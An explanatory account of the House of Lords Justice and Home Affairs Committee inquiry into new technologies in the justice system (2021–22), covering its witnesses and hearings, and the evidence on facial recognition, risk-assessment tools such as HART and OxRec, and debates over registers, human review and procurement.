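# The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee inquiry into new technologies in the justice system (2021–22)

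## The committee, its questions and the course of the inquiry

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee inquiry into new technologies examined the algorithms that police forces, prisons and other justice bodies in England and Wales were using in 2021. The committee wanted to find out what these tools were for, whether they worked, and who was accountable when they failed. The inquiry opened on 26 May 2021, according to UK Parliament's official record, *New technologies and the application of the law*. The committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022.

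### A new committee and its powers

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the United Kingdom Parliament. Select committees, small groups of members (peers) who look into a subject on the House's behalf, do much of its detailed work. A select committee can question people in public, publish what they say alongside written evidence, and recommend changes to law or practice. The government replies in writing and the House may hold a debate, but ministers do not have to accept the recommendations. In the November 2022 debate on this report, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022), the minister turned down a national statutory ethics committee for policing and cited the report itself as proof that Parliament provides scrutiny.

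Peers had formed the committee only in April 2021. Its chair, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Hamwee, told the same debate that the members knew little about new technologies at the start, according to Parallel Parliament. They did know about law and government. Baroness Hallett had been a judge for more than 20 years and specialised in criminal appeals. Lord Blunkett was a former Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing, and Lord Hunt of Wirral had also sat in the cabinet. Baroness Chakrabarti had directed Liberty, a civil liberties campaign group, for many years. The other seven of the twelve members were Lord Dholakia, Lord Ricketts and Baronesses Kennedy of The Shaws, Pidding, Primarolo, Sanderson of Welton and Shackleton of Belgravia.

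Peers must declare relevant outside interests, and several did so at the first hearing. In the transcript of that hearing, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Ricketts declares that he advises Lockheed Martin UK, part of an American arms manufacturer, and is a trustee of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. Primarolo was a non-executive director of a firm of solicitors, and Dholakia was a trustee of the Police Foundation, a policing think tank. According to Parallel Parliament, Hunt was a partner in the commercial law firm DAC Beachcroft, whose sector was under pressure from clients to automate.

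Chakrabarti had the most ties to the witnesses. She had worked with one at the Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) and with another at Liberty, and in about 1997 she had been a Home Office lawyer under a third, then a minister. She declared each connection, and a declared interest does not bar a member from asking questions. Still, she was one of the committee's most persistent questioners on facial recognition, and she shared a campaigning background with the technology's main critic among the witnesses.

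### What the committee asked

The committee published its call for written evidence, open to anyone, on 22 July 2021, with a deadline of 5 September. *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), a notice from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), gives the fuller wording. "New technologies" included machine learning, advanced algorithmic tools, artificial intelligence, and devices or systems that act wholly or partly on their own. "Application of the law" meant enforcing the law, discovering, deterring, rehabilitating or punishing people who break it, and predicting and preventing future offences. The inquiry covered England and Wales, though the committee welcomed evidence about Scotland, Northern Ireland and other countries.

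Both definitions are broad. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns an input into a result, and it can be simple enough to work out by hand. In a hypothetical example, a prison gives each new prisoner one point for each past conviction and three for any past escape, and sends everyone with more than five points to a closed prison. Machine learning produces the steps without a person writing them out. A developer gives a program thousands of old cases with known outcomes, and the program finds which features tended to go with which outcome, then applies those patterns to new people. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on the old cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, used a third term, data analytics, in its *Response to the call for evidence by the House of Lords*. There it means software that automatically finds patterns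 in personal data and uses them to predict, classify or score.

The House of Lords' *Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement* (2021) lists the committee's questions. The committee asked what such technologies should aim to achieve and when their use was acceptable. It asked whether advanced algorithms consistently gave reliable results, and how well police officers, judges, lawyers and the public understood them. It also asked about monitoring, about who should be accountable, and about transparency in how public bodies bought the tools, how they interpreted the results and what they used them for. Hamwee added that the committee would look at policing in particular, since around 90% of crimes now had a digital element, and would give some attention to areas such as rehabilitation.

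### Forty-three forces

The answers depended on how England and Wales organise their police. They had 43 local forces, each led by a chief constable (called a commissioner in London's two forces) who decided how to run operations and which equipment to buy. In most areas, voters also elected a police and crime commissioner, who set the force's priorities in a published plan and held the chief constable to account. In a few areas, including London, a mayor had that job. The law protected the chief constable's discretion over operations, so a police and crime commissioner could question a decision to use facial recognition but could not direct officers on the street.

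National bodies worked alongside this structure but did not command it. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief constables coordinate, had eleven committees responsible for particular areas of new technology. The College of Policing writes guidance and training. There was also a Police Digital Service, among others. When Hamwee asked the police witnesses for a family tree of all the organisations involved, the first response was that it would look more like a bush.

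Central government did not necessarily know which tools police forces were using, so a parliamentary committee that wanted a list had no obvious office to ask. Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, gave Lancashire as an example at the last hearing (Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). He said that if the force acquired software to predict who was likely to commit murder, it would not necessarily notify him, though it would tell its elected commissioner.

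### The seven hearings

The committee heard 20 witnesses and numbered its questions from 1 to 111, often with several exchanges under one number.

| Date | Subject | Witnesses | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2021 | Scoping | Sylvie Delacroix (University of Birmingham), Carole McCartney (Northumbria University), Charles Raab (University of Edinburgh) | 1–24 |
| 20 July 2021 | How AI works | David Leslie (Alan Turing Institute), Michael Wooldridge (University of Oxford) | 25–38 |
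| 7 September 2021 | Experience abroad | Elizabeth Joh (University of California, Davis), Colin Gavaghan (University of Otago), Rosamunde Van Brakel (Tilburg University and Vrije Universiteit Brussel) | 39–51 |
| 12 October 2021 | Tools in use in England and Wales | Karen Yeung (Birmingham Law School), Peter Dawson (Prison Reform Trust), Silkie Carlo (Big Brother Watch) | 52–67 |
| 19 October 2021 | Buying and selling | Sandra Wachter (University of Oxford), Liam Owens (Semantics 21), David Lewis (former deputy chief constable of Dorset) | 68–82 |
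| 23 November 2021 | The police view | Paul Taylor (National Police Chiefs' Council), David Tucker (College of Policing), Alun Michael and Darryl Preston (police and crime commissioners) | 83–98 |
| 12 January 2022 | The government view | Kit Malthouse (policing minister), Christophe Prince (Home Office) | 99–111 |

At the first hearing, Hamwee told the three academics that the committee was still working out what to explore, and asked them which technologies were in use and where. They could give examples but no overall picture. McCartney doubted that anyone could answer comprehensively, and Hamwee replied that this was why the inquiry had started.

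On 13 July, the peers attended a meeting of the West Midlands police ethics committee and had a private briefing on its work. Since 2019 the committee had advised the chief constable and the police and crime commissioner on proposals from the force's data analytics lab. The commissioner's office described the committee's members as academics and practitioners in data science, human rights, privacy and law, along with policing and criminal justice experts (West Midlands PCC, 2021). It is unclear whether the peers travelled there, since the public hearings on either side of that date took place by video. This was their closest look at how police algorithms were scrutinised in practice, but the commissioner's office promoted the force as a leader in the field, and the peers could learn little from it about forces without such a committee.

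The hearing on 20 July was almost a tutorial on AI. *Lords to discuss new technologies for law enforcement* (House of Lords, 2021) lists questions that begin with how advanced algorithms work, then turn to whether AI does better than human intelligence and what AI might look like in 2040. The committee issued its call for evidence on 22 July.

In September the committee turned to the United States, New Zealand and Belgium. According to its *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), it planned to ask where algorithmic tools had or had not succeeded, and whether anything about England and Wales looked odd from outside. The lack of an overall picture of how such tools were used turned out to be common. Gavaghan, who also chaired an expert panel for the New Zealand police, told the committee that his country first tried to survey its own use of them only in 2018. Joh described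 tens of thousands of American police forces that experimented more or less as they liked.

The next hearing dealt with tools already in use. Dawson, whose charity works on prison conditions, had written to the committee about the digital system that helps assign prisoners to security categories. Carlo, whose group campaigns against surveillance, had written about facial recognition, and Yeung covered the law. Dawson offered his case partly as an example of good practice, because the Prison Service had run a pilot and consulted his organisation. He also said he would not call the tool particularly sophisticated as AI, so the broad definition in the call for evidence had some effect on which tools the committee heard about. Carlo and Yeung were far more critical, and Chakrabarti remarked that the police would no doubt want to reply.

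A week later the committee took evidence on the market for these technologies. The House of Lords' *Lords to explore how new technologies for the application of the law* (2021) announced witnesses from both the buying and selling sides. Lewis had been the police chiefs' lead on ethics, and Owens ran a company that sells software for finding images of child sexual abuse on seized devices. Hamwee, who had expected Owens only to make clear that he did not speak for the whole private sector, cut short his opening statement. Owens was the only supplier to appear, and his product sorts material that the police already hold, so the committee never questioned a company that sold live facial recognition or crime prediction. The transcript in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's own series is headed "Monday 19 October 2021", but that day was a Tuesday, as given in the UK Parliament record.

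The committee took evidence from the police in November on their practices, needs and vision. Taylor had become policing's first chief scientific adviser that May. Of the two commissioners, Michael came from South Wales, whose force had been the first to deploy automatic facial recognition, whereas Preston said his area had not deployed some of the biometric technologies. Malthouse, the last witness, appeared in January and described the government's enthusiasm as "enormous". He was a minister in both the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, so his responsibilities matched the inquiry's range, from arrest to prison. But when Hamwee asked about the government's planned policy paper on governing AI, he referred the committee to the business and digital departments, neither of which sent a witness.

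This order let the police and the minister answer criticisms already on the public record. The critics did not return to reply in person, though Hamwee invited witnesses to follow up in writing.

### Who wrote in, and who was absent

According to *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, a passage of its report, the committee sent its call to more than 300 potentially interested parties and reviewed 55 written submissions. Its specialist adviser was Marion Oswald of Northumbria University. At the first hearing, McCartney had mentioned a survey of police technology by Oswald and a co-author. The members also held a seminar on regulation with Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank.

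A wider range of bodies gave written evidence than appeared at the hearings. Avon and Somerset Police defended their use of data analytics, and the software company SAS wrote in favour of analytical tools. The campaign group Liberty (2021) also made a submission. Academic submissions included *Response to Call for Evidence* by Edwards, McAuley and colleagues (2021), from four universities, and *Written expert statement on new technologies and the application of law* by Wienroth, McCartney and colleagues.

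No regulator appeared in person. The closest was Tucker, whose College of Policing was about to issue guidance on live facial recognition, but guidance falls short of enforcement. Raab sat on a Home Office ethics group for biometrics and forensics but made clear that he was speaking for himself. The ICO had investigated live facial recognition and issued an enforcement notice over the Gangs Matrix, the Metropolitan Police's database of suspected gang members. Its written submission set out what the law required and where it had intervened. But the peers could not press it on how often it checked police systems or why it had acted in one case and not another, which seems a real loss for an inquiry so concerned with accountability.

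Ten of the 20 witnesses worked at universities or research institutes. They were well placed to explain the law, the risks and the state of the research, and the police and government witnesses could say who was responsible for what, but no witness could supply an inventory of the tools. No serving chief constable or member of the Prison Service gave oral evidence, and no witness appeared as an officer who used the software on shift.

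The call for evidence had asked for the "lived experiences" of people who came into contact with the technology, but at the hearings no witness spoke as someone whom the police had stopped after an alert, or whom a program had scored or categorised. Gavaghan had raised this problem in September. He said that committees of "white, middle-class university professors" like him might miss some of the risks, and that the people most affected needed to be involved early. Five weeks later Carlo told the peers about a man in south Wales whom officers had detained in a pub, on a night out with his girlfriend, because facial recognition had flagged him.

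## The tools examined and the evidence on whether they worked

At the first hearing, Lord Ricketts asked the three academics whether these technologies worked. Delacroix answered that nobody could say in general, because it depended on what a tool was meant to predict. McCartney said that nobody was collecting the data that would settle it, according to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's transcript. Later witnesses gave figures for only a handful of tools, and those figures measured quite different things.

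### Live facial recognition

Before a deployment, the police choose a watchlist, and the software turns each face on it into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. A camera films people as they walk past. The software makes a template of each passing face, compares it with each one on the watchlist, and scores how alike the two faces are. If a score passes a set threshold, officers receive an alert on a tablet, with the watchlist photograph beside the picture of the passer-by, and decide whether to stop the person. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people the police are looking for.

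On 12 October 2021, Carlo told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that the Metropolitan Police had achieved eleven true matches in four or five years, and that 93% of its matches in that time had been false. Yeung told the same hearing that the force had scanned 500,000 faces in eleven trials and made nine or ten arrests. The two may have been counting different periods, since Carlo spoke of the whole history of deployment and Yeung only of the trials.

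If eleven true matches made up the remaining 7%, Carlo's figures imply about 157 alerts, of which 146 were wrong. If Yeung's 500,000 faces came from the same deployments, the false alerts amounted to about 0.03% of faces scanned, or one for every 3,400. A campaigner could therefore cite 93% and a police force 0.03% for the same 146 mistakes. An officer who has just received an alert needs the 93%, because it shows how little the alert proves. The 0.03% is more useful to someone who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged when passing a camera.

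The 93% also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the camera. If the software had correctly recognised 110 people instead of 11 and made the same 146 mistakes, 57% of its alerts would have been false. A force can therefore lower this figure by placing the camera where more people on the watchlist are likely to pass, without changing the software.

A true match did not always lead to an arrest. Carlo said that at one Remembrance Sunday event the police used a watchlist from the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a unit concerned with people who are obsessed with public figures. The police did not want to arrest the people on it, who by Carlo's account essentially had mental health problems. Yeung added that many of the people the police did arrest were wanted for very trivial offences. The number of matches or arrests is not a good measure of public benefit without a description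 of the watchlist.

### Missed suspects and the conduct of the trials

Yeung also objected that the London trials produced no data on missed suspects. The police had searched for real suspects, so nobody knew how many had walked past without an alert. Researchers in Germany and France had used volunteers, whose movements they could check. But at the same hearing Carlo cited an evaluation in which the Metropolitan Police tested the software on its own officers and found that it was less likely to recognise women correctly. To find this, the force must have known which officers had passed the camera and which the software had missed. Yeung's statement therefore seems too strong. Some data on misses existed, although they came from police officers in a test and not from fugitives, who might look away or take another street.

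Yeung's criticism of the method is harder to answer. She said that the police changed their procedures from one trial to the next, so the combined results do not reflect any single way of using the system. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had evaluated the trials, and Yeung could not see how it had concluded that they were a success. In June, McCartney had made much the same criticism of the police in South Wales, saying that they put the technology "out into the wild" and kept an eye on it, which was not how scientific trials worked.

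The University of Essex had also reviewed the London trials, at the force's request. Carlo described its report as damning on accuracy and said the university thought a court might well find the deployments unlawful. Citing the report, she also said that alerts strongly influenced the officers who received them. She had once sat in a police van and seen the software match men with women. Any officer would catch such mistakes, but less obvious ones could lead to a stop. On another deployment, the software misidentified a 14-year-old Black schoolboy in his uniform, and she saw four plain-clothes officers hold him against a wall in a side street and ask for his fingerprints, phone and identification. This is one campaigner's account and does not show how often such stops happened.

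Using the cameras openly made the results even harder to interpret. By February 2020, Carlo said, officers were handing out leaflets and putting up signs that pointed to the cameras, so anyone who feared being on a watchlist could avoid them. Baroness Shackleton asked how many people the cameras deterred from crime, but acknowledged there could be no statistics on this.

### Racial bias and the threshold

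In January 2022 Malthouse told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that testing had found no detectable racial bias in the facial recognition algorithm. His official, Prince, said the tests were done by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. NIST tests algorithms from many developers, and in 2019 it reported differences between demographic groups in most of those it had studied, though in some it detected no such difference in false matches. The minister's claim could therefore be true of some algorithms and not others, and neither he nor Prince said which one they meant. Prince also said that the Home Office did not hold evaluations of the algorithms that police forces were using, or details of their deployments.

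In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police software against a watchlist of 178,000 images, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. At a threshold of 0.64 or higher, there were no false matches. Between 0.60 and 0.62 there were eight, with no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. Eight errors are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference, so this result is weak evidence that the software was fair. At lower thresholds, Black people were more likely than Asian or white people to be falsely matched. The software recognised Asian women most reliably and Black women least, though the rates were close. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, told MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

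### What the Court of Appeal decided

The main legal test of live facial recognition was a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police, which reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. Baroness Hallett recalled that the court had not found the force's use of the technology disproportionate, while Carlo understood that the judges had not ruled on proportionality. Hallett was right, as the court considered proportionality and rejected that part of the appeal, although it weighed only the effect on Bridges and not on everyone the cameras had scanned. Bridges won on other grounds, chiefly that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

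The court also dealt with bias. Yeung told the peers that the supplier had assured the court that the training data were representative, but had not shown the data to the court or the police. The judges held that the police could not rely on such an assurance and had to do more themselves to meet their equality duty. They found that the force had failed to check for bias, not that the software was biased.

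Hallett and Ricketts were more interested in retrospective use. Hallett knew of very serious crimes in which facial recognition evidence had helped to prove guilt. Ricketts mentioned the Salisbury poisonings of 2018, where camera footage had made it possible to trace the suspects' movements, but he did not say that software had identified them. These cases show that stored images can be valuable, but they don't establish an error rate. Carlo accepted that comparing one suspect's picture with a lawful database of custody images had clear uses. However, she said the existing database held 20 million images, including several hundred thousand that the Biometrics Commissioner considered unlawful to keep.

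### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Nobody can check a risk assessment algorithm's forecast until the period it covers has passed. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was an early example of such an algorithm. Researchers installed it in mid-2016 to help custody officers decide what to do with people after arrest, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*.

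The researchers began with 104,000 custody records covering five years, each with a two-year follow-up. Most inputs concerned a person's offending history, but Carlo told the committee that they also included postcode, which she saw as a clear route to discrimination. A postcode can indicate ethnicity or poverty even if the program has no data on either.

HART used a random forest, a method that builds a large number of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of simple questions about age, past offences and so on to place a new suspect in a risk band, and the forecast is the most common result. High risk meant a serious new offence within two years, moderate risk meant a less serious one, and low risk meant none. The force could decide which errors it most wanted to avoid. The worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence, and a model built to avoid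 that will tend to put more people in the higher bands.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2017), an article co-written by the committee's later adviser Marion Oswald, discusses the first validation of HART, which tested the model on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to build it. HART's risk band was correct 62.8% of the time, against an estimate of 68.5% during development. Accuracy fell most for the group that mattered most to the police, people who went on to commit a serious offence. HART had put only 52.7% of them in the high band, against an expected 72.6%.

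Whether 62.8% made the tool worth having depends partly on how often custody sergeants are wrong, so Durham had its officers record their own forecasts. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported that HART was slightly more accurate overall than the sergeants over a two-year pilot. This comparison is more useful than the 62.8% alone, although Geoffrey Barnes, who oversaw the study, was affiliated with Cambridge, the university behind the tool. The report appeared on 25 January 2022, thirteen days after the committee's last hearing. Carlo had already spoken of HART in the past tense the previous October.

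### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Delacroix and Yeung warned that a program of this kind may not predict crime at all. To learn who commits offences, it would need a record of every offence and offender. No such record exists, because victims do not report many crimes and the police do not solve many of the reported ones. Developers often use arrests instead, and Yeung said the resulting tools should be called "re-arrest predictors".

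Suppose two districts each have 100 people who commit the same offences, but the police patrol one district twice as heavily and arrest 20 people there and ten in the other. A program trained on these arrests will score residents of the heavily patrolled district as twice as risky, although people in both districts behave the same way. If the patrols stay the same, testing the program against later arrests will not expose the error and may even make the program look accurate.

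Predictive policing tools that forecast places can reinforce their own errors. The program marks a heavily patrolled district as a likely site of crime, the force sends more officers, the officers make more arrests, and those arrests enter the next round of data. Carlo used this argument against PredPol, a commercial program of this kind from the United States. She told the peers that it was in use in the UK, but gave no results. How far the criticism applies depends on the data. Delacroix thought that predicting burglaries might not be too problematic, but that a tool that claimed to predict future crime in general would definitely not work.

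American experience gave the committee some reason to doubt predictive policing. Joh told it that a small city in California, one of the first to adopt the software, had banned it in 2020. Los Angeles had cut back its programs after outside audits found weak oversight and inconsistent use. Those audits criticised how the police ran the programs, so they are only indirect evidence on whether the forecasts were right.

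### What a 40% false positive rate means

In November, Ricketts asked Tucker about OxRec, an Oxford University tool that estimates the risk of violent reoffending after prison. He understood that the College of Policing was evaluating it and that its reported false positive rate was 40%, and he asked Tucker whether that concerned him. According to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's transcript, Tucker did not know the case. He said that "when you have everything looking like high risk, nothing is high risk", and that the police should tolerate fewer false positives where a person's liberty was at stake.

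The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool nevertheless flags. It is easy to mistake for the share of flagged people who do not reoffend. The first English study of OxRec appeared in 2023, too late to be the source of Ricketts's figure, but it allows a check. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770 people who left prison for the Thames Valley area in the year to March 2018. They flagged anyone with an estimated two-year risk of at least 40%. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

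| | Violent reoffence recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 589 | 462 | 1,051 |
| Not flagged | 176 | 543 | 719 |
| Total | 765 | 1,005 | 1,770 |

The false positive rate was 462 out of 1,005, or 46%. Over one year, with a cut-off of 30%, it was 41%, so the figure Ricketts had heard was about right. Among the people flagged over two years, 44% had no recorded violent reoffence, which is the figure comparable to Carlo's 93% for facial recognition. The tool also missed 176 of the 765 people who did reoffend. Its ability to rank people was moderate. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would score the reoffender higher about 71% of the time.

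The English study counted a person as reoffending if the police suspected them of a violent offence, whether or not a court convicted them, so even this is not quite a measure of violence. On that basis 43% reoffended within two years. In the Swedish population used to build the tool (Fazel, Chang and colleagues, 2016, *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*), the rate was 21%, but only convictions counted. The English researchers had to recalibrate OxRec because the observed risk was two to three times the predicted risk. They also lacked data on education and income, and took signs of mental illness and addiction from warnings recorded by police and custody staff, not from diagnoses. The inputs included immigrant status and neighbourhood deprivation, two kinds of data that Lord Dholakia had questioned at the November hearing.

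Beaudry and colleagues argue that false positives are tolerable if the consequences are harmless, such as an offer of treatment. That seems reasonable for drug treatment, but they also suggest using OxRec to identify people for more intensive supervision, which is hard to call harmless for the 462. Seena Fazel led the Swedish study and co-wrote the English one, so a validation by an unconnected team would carry more weight. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, by Dickson, Short and colleagues, sets out plans for a larger validation on people released between 2008 and 2021, but Fazel is a co-author of that paper too.

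Most risk tools face a further difficulty that Wachter described to the committee. If a parole board keeps a person in prison because of a high score, nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended. OxRec's English test largely avoided this because everyone in it had left prison, but once officials begin to act on the scores, their actions will affect the results.

### The Gangs Matrix and prisoner categories

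The Gangs Matrix had no comparable outcome to test. There was no independent record of who really belonged to a gang, so an accuracy rate would have meant very little. Yeung said that the Metropolitan Police filled the database with opinions from officers, schools and community workers, such as that someone had spent time with a known gang member. Many of the people on it were children. The database showed each person as red, amber or green, and Yeung complained that the colour made an opinion look like an objective finding. An auditor could still check whether officers had followed the rules for adding a name.

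The digital tool for categorising prisoners was more modest and better documented. It suggests a category at the start of a sentence, which prison staff can overrule. The category matters because the prisons in which someone serves an indeterminate sentence can affect their chance of early release. Staff had always weighed similar factors, but on paper and prison by prison, so the Prison Service could not easily compare decisions. The new version gave more weight to the risk of crime inside prison and less to the original offence and the length of the sentence.

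Dawson was impressed by the equality analysis, which had identified possible race discrimination in advance, though he wanted it to distinguish more finely between ethnic groups. Such an analysis cannot show whether unfairness followed, and Dawson was still waiting for the promised evaluation. He doubted that individual governors could assess this themselves, because a single prison might hold too few people from a minority for a difference to be statistically meaningful. A prisoner's challenge to the decision was kept on paper, outside the system, and did not follow the prisoner to the next jail.

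Dawson also objected to the word "prediction". He said the tool could suggest that one prisoner was more likely than another to cause trouble, which was useful for deciding whom to watch or help. He warned against reading more into such scores, citing the indeterminate sentences that England and Wales had introduced some 20 years earlier on the assumption that officials could tell who would commit very serious crimes. He said that assumption was false and that prisons had held well over 10,000 people because of it.

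### Filtering abuse images

Semantics 21's software only changes the order in which investigators look at seized images, putting those most likely to show abuse first. It does not forecast anything. If someone still looks at the remaining images, an error may mean that an officer reaches a victim's picture late, but it does not by itself put an innocent person under suspicion.

Owens told the peers that forces had used new technologies, including his own, to cut their backlogs from fourteen months to ten weeks, a fall of more than 80%. Later in the same hearing he spoke of a fall from fourteen months to ten months, which is less than 30%. He may have had different forces in mind, or one figure may have been a slip, but he named no force and gave no figures for staffing or caseload. He also cited Canada as a model. By his account, a court ruling there had imposed a strict time limit on cases,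 which could have shortened the queues with or without his software.

A supplier's success story can show that an improvement is possible, and the committee could have asked the forces concerned for their records. Owens himself dismissed other companies' claims of 97% accuracy in detecting abuse material as unachievable with the data available, and said such a figure might come from a controlled test on 100 people.

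## What witnesses and written submissions disagreed about

Almost every witness wanted the police to be more open about their algorithms, but they disagreed about whether the law should require it. There were similar disagreements over human review, purchasing and accountability. Police witnesses and the minister generally trusted chief constables to act well within existing law, while most of the academics and campaigners wanted enforceable duties.

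### A public register

Because there was no official list, outsiders had to ask each force. Liberty (2021) reported that it sent 90 freedom of information requests to police forces across the UK in 2018 and learned that 14 forces had introduced predictive policing programs or planned to. The requests gave Liberty only a partial answer, which covered one kind of tool and was three years old by the time of the inquiry.

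In June 2021 Delacroix told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that there should be a national register, perhaps at the British Library, of every algorithm in the justice system. Approved bodies would regularly audit the algorithms on the public's behalf, and the justice system should not use products from companies that refused to take part. Yeung and Carlo also asked for a register, and Dawson wanted one for equality assessments. He told the committee that the Ministry of Justice kept no central record of these assessments, so it could not say how often officials had found a risk of discrimination and gone ahead anyway.

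Owens at first objected that a register would stifle innovation. He then explained to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that he feared a rule allowing police to use only registered products, because forces could then no longer help to develop new ones. That is a fair objection to an approved list, but not to an inventory, which a force could update on the day it began a trial. Lewis supported publication. He said the National Police Chiefs' Council had accepted, at the end of 2020, his recommendation to keep an up-to-date record, though he called it a massive task and suggested starting with the most controversial algorithms.

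The government was already piloting a transparency standard, a common format for publishing details of algorithms, but its use was voluntary. Malthouse told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that any good chief constable would see that openness helped to win public trust. He did not rule out a legal duty, but feared that legislation would have to be prescriptive and might hold back new ideas. This seems a weak argument against a register, since a law can require forces to disclose the technologies they use without restricting their choice.

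Malthouse also worried about suppliers' trade secrets, but said defendants could always bring an expert to test the technology in court. But Joh had already told the committee that American defendants often did not know which tools had led the police to them, so they could hardly challenge the results. A court hearing also does not help someone whom officers stop and release. Leaving disclosure to officials had not worked especially well in New Zealand either. Gavaghan said even the minister responsible for immigration had been surprised to learn that the immigration service used algorithms.

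### Whether human review protects people

The Home Secretary had told the committee that people would always make the decisions about people. When Chakrabarti asked how the police ensured this, Taylor said it was "almost entirely the case". He said that forces compared a new tool's answers with those of their existing methods for a period, and that his own role included sampling the results later. Michael added that an officer always checked a facial recognition alert. Chakrabarti noted that Taylor had spoken of a human "in the loop" and not "in control".

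Raab had warned in June of a culture of deference, in which officers who cannot see how an algorithm reached its result feel unqualified to question it. McCartney made the related point that the power to overrule an algorithm is useful only to someone who understands the algorithm well enough to notice its mistakes.

Figures in Liberty's submission allow a rough test of whether human review reduces errors. University of Essex researchers watched six deployments of live facial recognition in London, in which the software produced 42 eligible matches. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. If the officers were right about all 16 they dismissed, 79% of the alerts with a known result were wrong (30 of 38), compared with 64% of those that led to a stop. Human review therefore helped, but most of the people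 officers stopped were still the wrong person.

Joh described a case from Michigan in which human review failed completely. The police ran a store camera's image of a shoplifter through facial recognition software, which suggested several possible matches. They put a picture of one of these men in a photo line-up and showed it to the store's security manager, who picked him out. The police arrested the man and later admitted their mistake. The line-up was a poor check on the software, which had selected the man because he looked like the person on camera.

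Gavaghan warned that a human in the loop could become a "regulatory placebo", but officers do not always defer to the software. Van Brakel said that many police officers disliked predictive policing software because it ignored their experience, and that some forces had stopped using it for that reason. Whether officers defer may depend on what they already know. Someone who has patrolled a district for years can check a map of predicted crime against that knowledge, whereas an officer who receives a facial recognition alert about a stranger has little to go on except two photographs.

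Training might help, but Tucker said there was "very little mandatory training in policing". The College of Policing trained officers on national systems such as the Police National Computer, but forces bought most other technology locally, and the College could not provide a course for each product. Tucker thought this mattered less than it seemed, because all police training covered human rights, ethics and accountability. Taylor said that most products came with a training package. Neither answer is fully satisfactory, because an officer can know that a stop must be justified without knowing how often the alerts are wrong, and a supplier has little reason to dwell on its product's failures. Dawson thought that much of what the peers had heard about the limits of such tools would never reach the prison staff who had to use them.

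Malthouse accepted that trusting technology too much is dangerous. He cited the Post Office scandal, in which courts imprisoned innocent branch managers because people believed an accounting system could not be wrong. He also agreed with Lord Blunkett that skills varied across the police, but offered no minimum standard of training.

Carlo worried instead that human review might weaken other protections. Data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and it required the police to notify anyone about whom they made one. She knew of no case in which anyone had received such a notice. If a brief look by an officer is enough to make a decision "human", the police can easily avoid the duty to notify.

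### Buying tools that are hard to test

At the end of the first hearing, Raab urged the peers to look at how the police dealt with suppliers, whom he called very persuasive. Carlo later said she understood that the Japanese company NEC had approached police forces about live facial recognition and at first provided it at little or no cost. She thought this was why British police had gone further with the technology than forces elsewhere in Europe. She also complained that nobody had begun by asking why the police needed it.

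Joh said that a few years earlier the largest American maker of police body-worn cameras had offered every police department in the country a free year. Departments that accepted had to use the company's software and store their video on its servers. By the end of the year they had so much video there that many presumably felt obliged to stay with the company. Michael hesitated to say that this could never happen in the UK, but thought that chief constables and commissioners would challenge it. Lewis was less sure, saying that forces followed the rules well when they bought through the proper routes, but that some deals grew out of personal relationships between officers and suppliers.

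Owens, by contrast, thought that forces were too slow to adopt useful tools, preferring a familiar backlog to the risk of blame if something new failed. Lewis partly agreed, saying that many senior officers lacked confidence with technology and needed training, and that the market was small and complex, which favoured existing suppliers. When Baroness Kennedy asked Owens for an innovation that regulation had blocked, he described having to pay an American organisation for access to Britain's own database of child abuse images. Kennedy replied that this sounded like a financial obstacle. Owens then mentioned having to give copies of his technology to American agencies, but his evidence was a better case for reforming procurement than for lighter regulation. He and Carlo could both be right, because a force that cannot judge a product may well turn down a good one and accept a bad one.

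Taylor acknowledged that the police did not have the resources to test new technologies fully, so chief constables and commissioners were "only partially informed" when they decided whether to use one. He could try to make suppliers responsible for testing, but the extra work might make their products unprofitable. This is hard to reconcile with his assurances about human review, because officers cannot allow for flaws that nobody has tested for.

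A police force that tested for bias might still choose a bad test. Wachter's team had examined 20 bias tests and found that 13 did not meet the standards of equality law in the UK and the European Union. Some of these tests compare a program's results with past human decisions to check whether it makes equally few errors for each group, so a program that copies unfair decisions can pass. The finding is about tests that researchers had proposed, many of them American, so it does not mean that 65% of police tools were unlawful. Wachter had also developed a rival test, which gave her some interest in the result, though she said that Amazon was already using it.

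New Zealand's experience shows why bias is difficult to remove. Officials took ethnicity out of an algorithm that predicted reoffending, and the results did not change. Gavaghan pointed out that other information, such as where someone lived, might be conveying much the same information as ethnicity, although people had at first welcomed the result as proof that ethnicity had never mattered much. He was more hopeful about a trial of software that predicted crime hotspots. The police gave it only crimes reported to them, not those officers had found themselves, so that extra patrols would not automatically make an area look more criminal.

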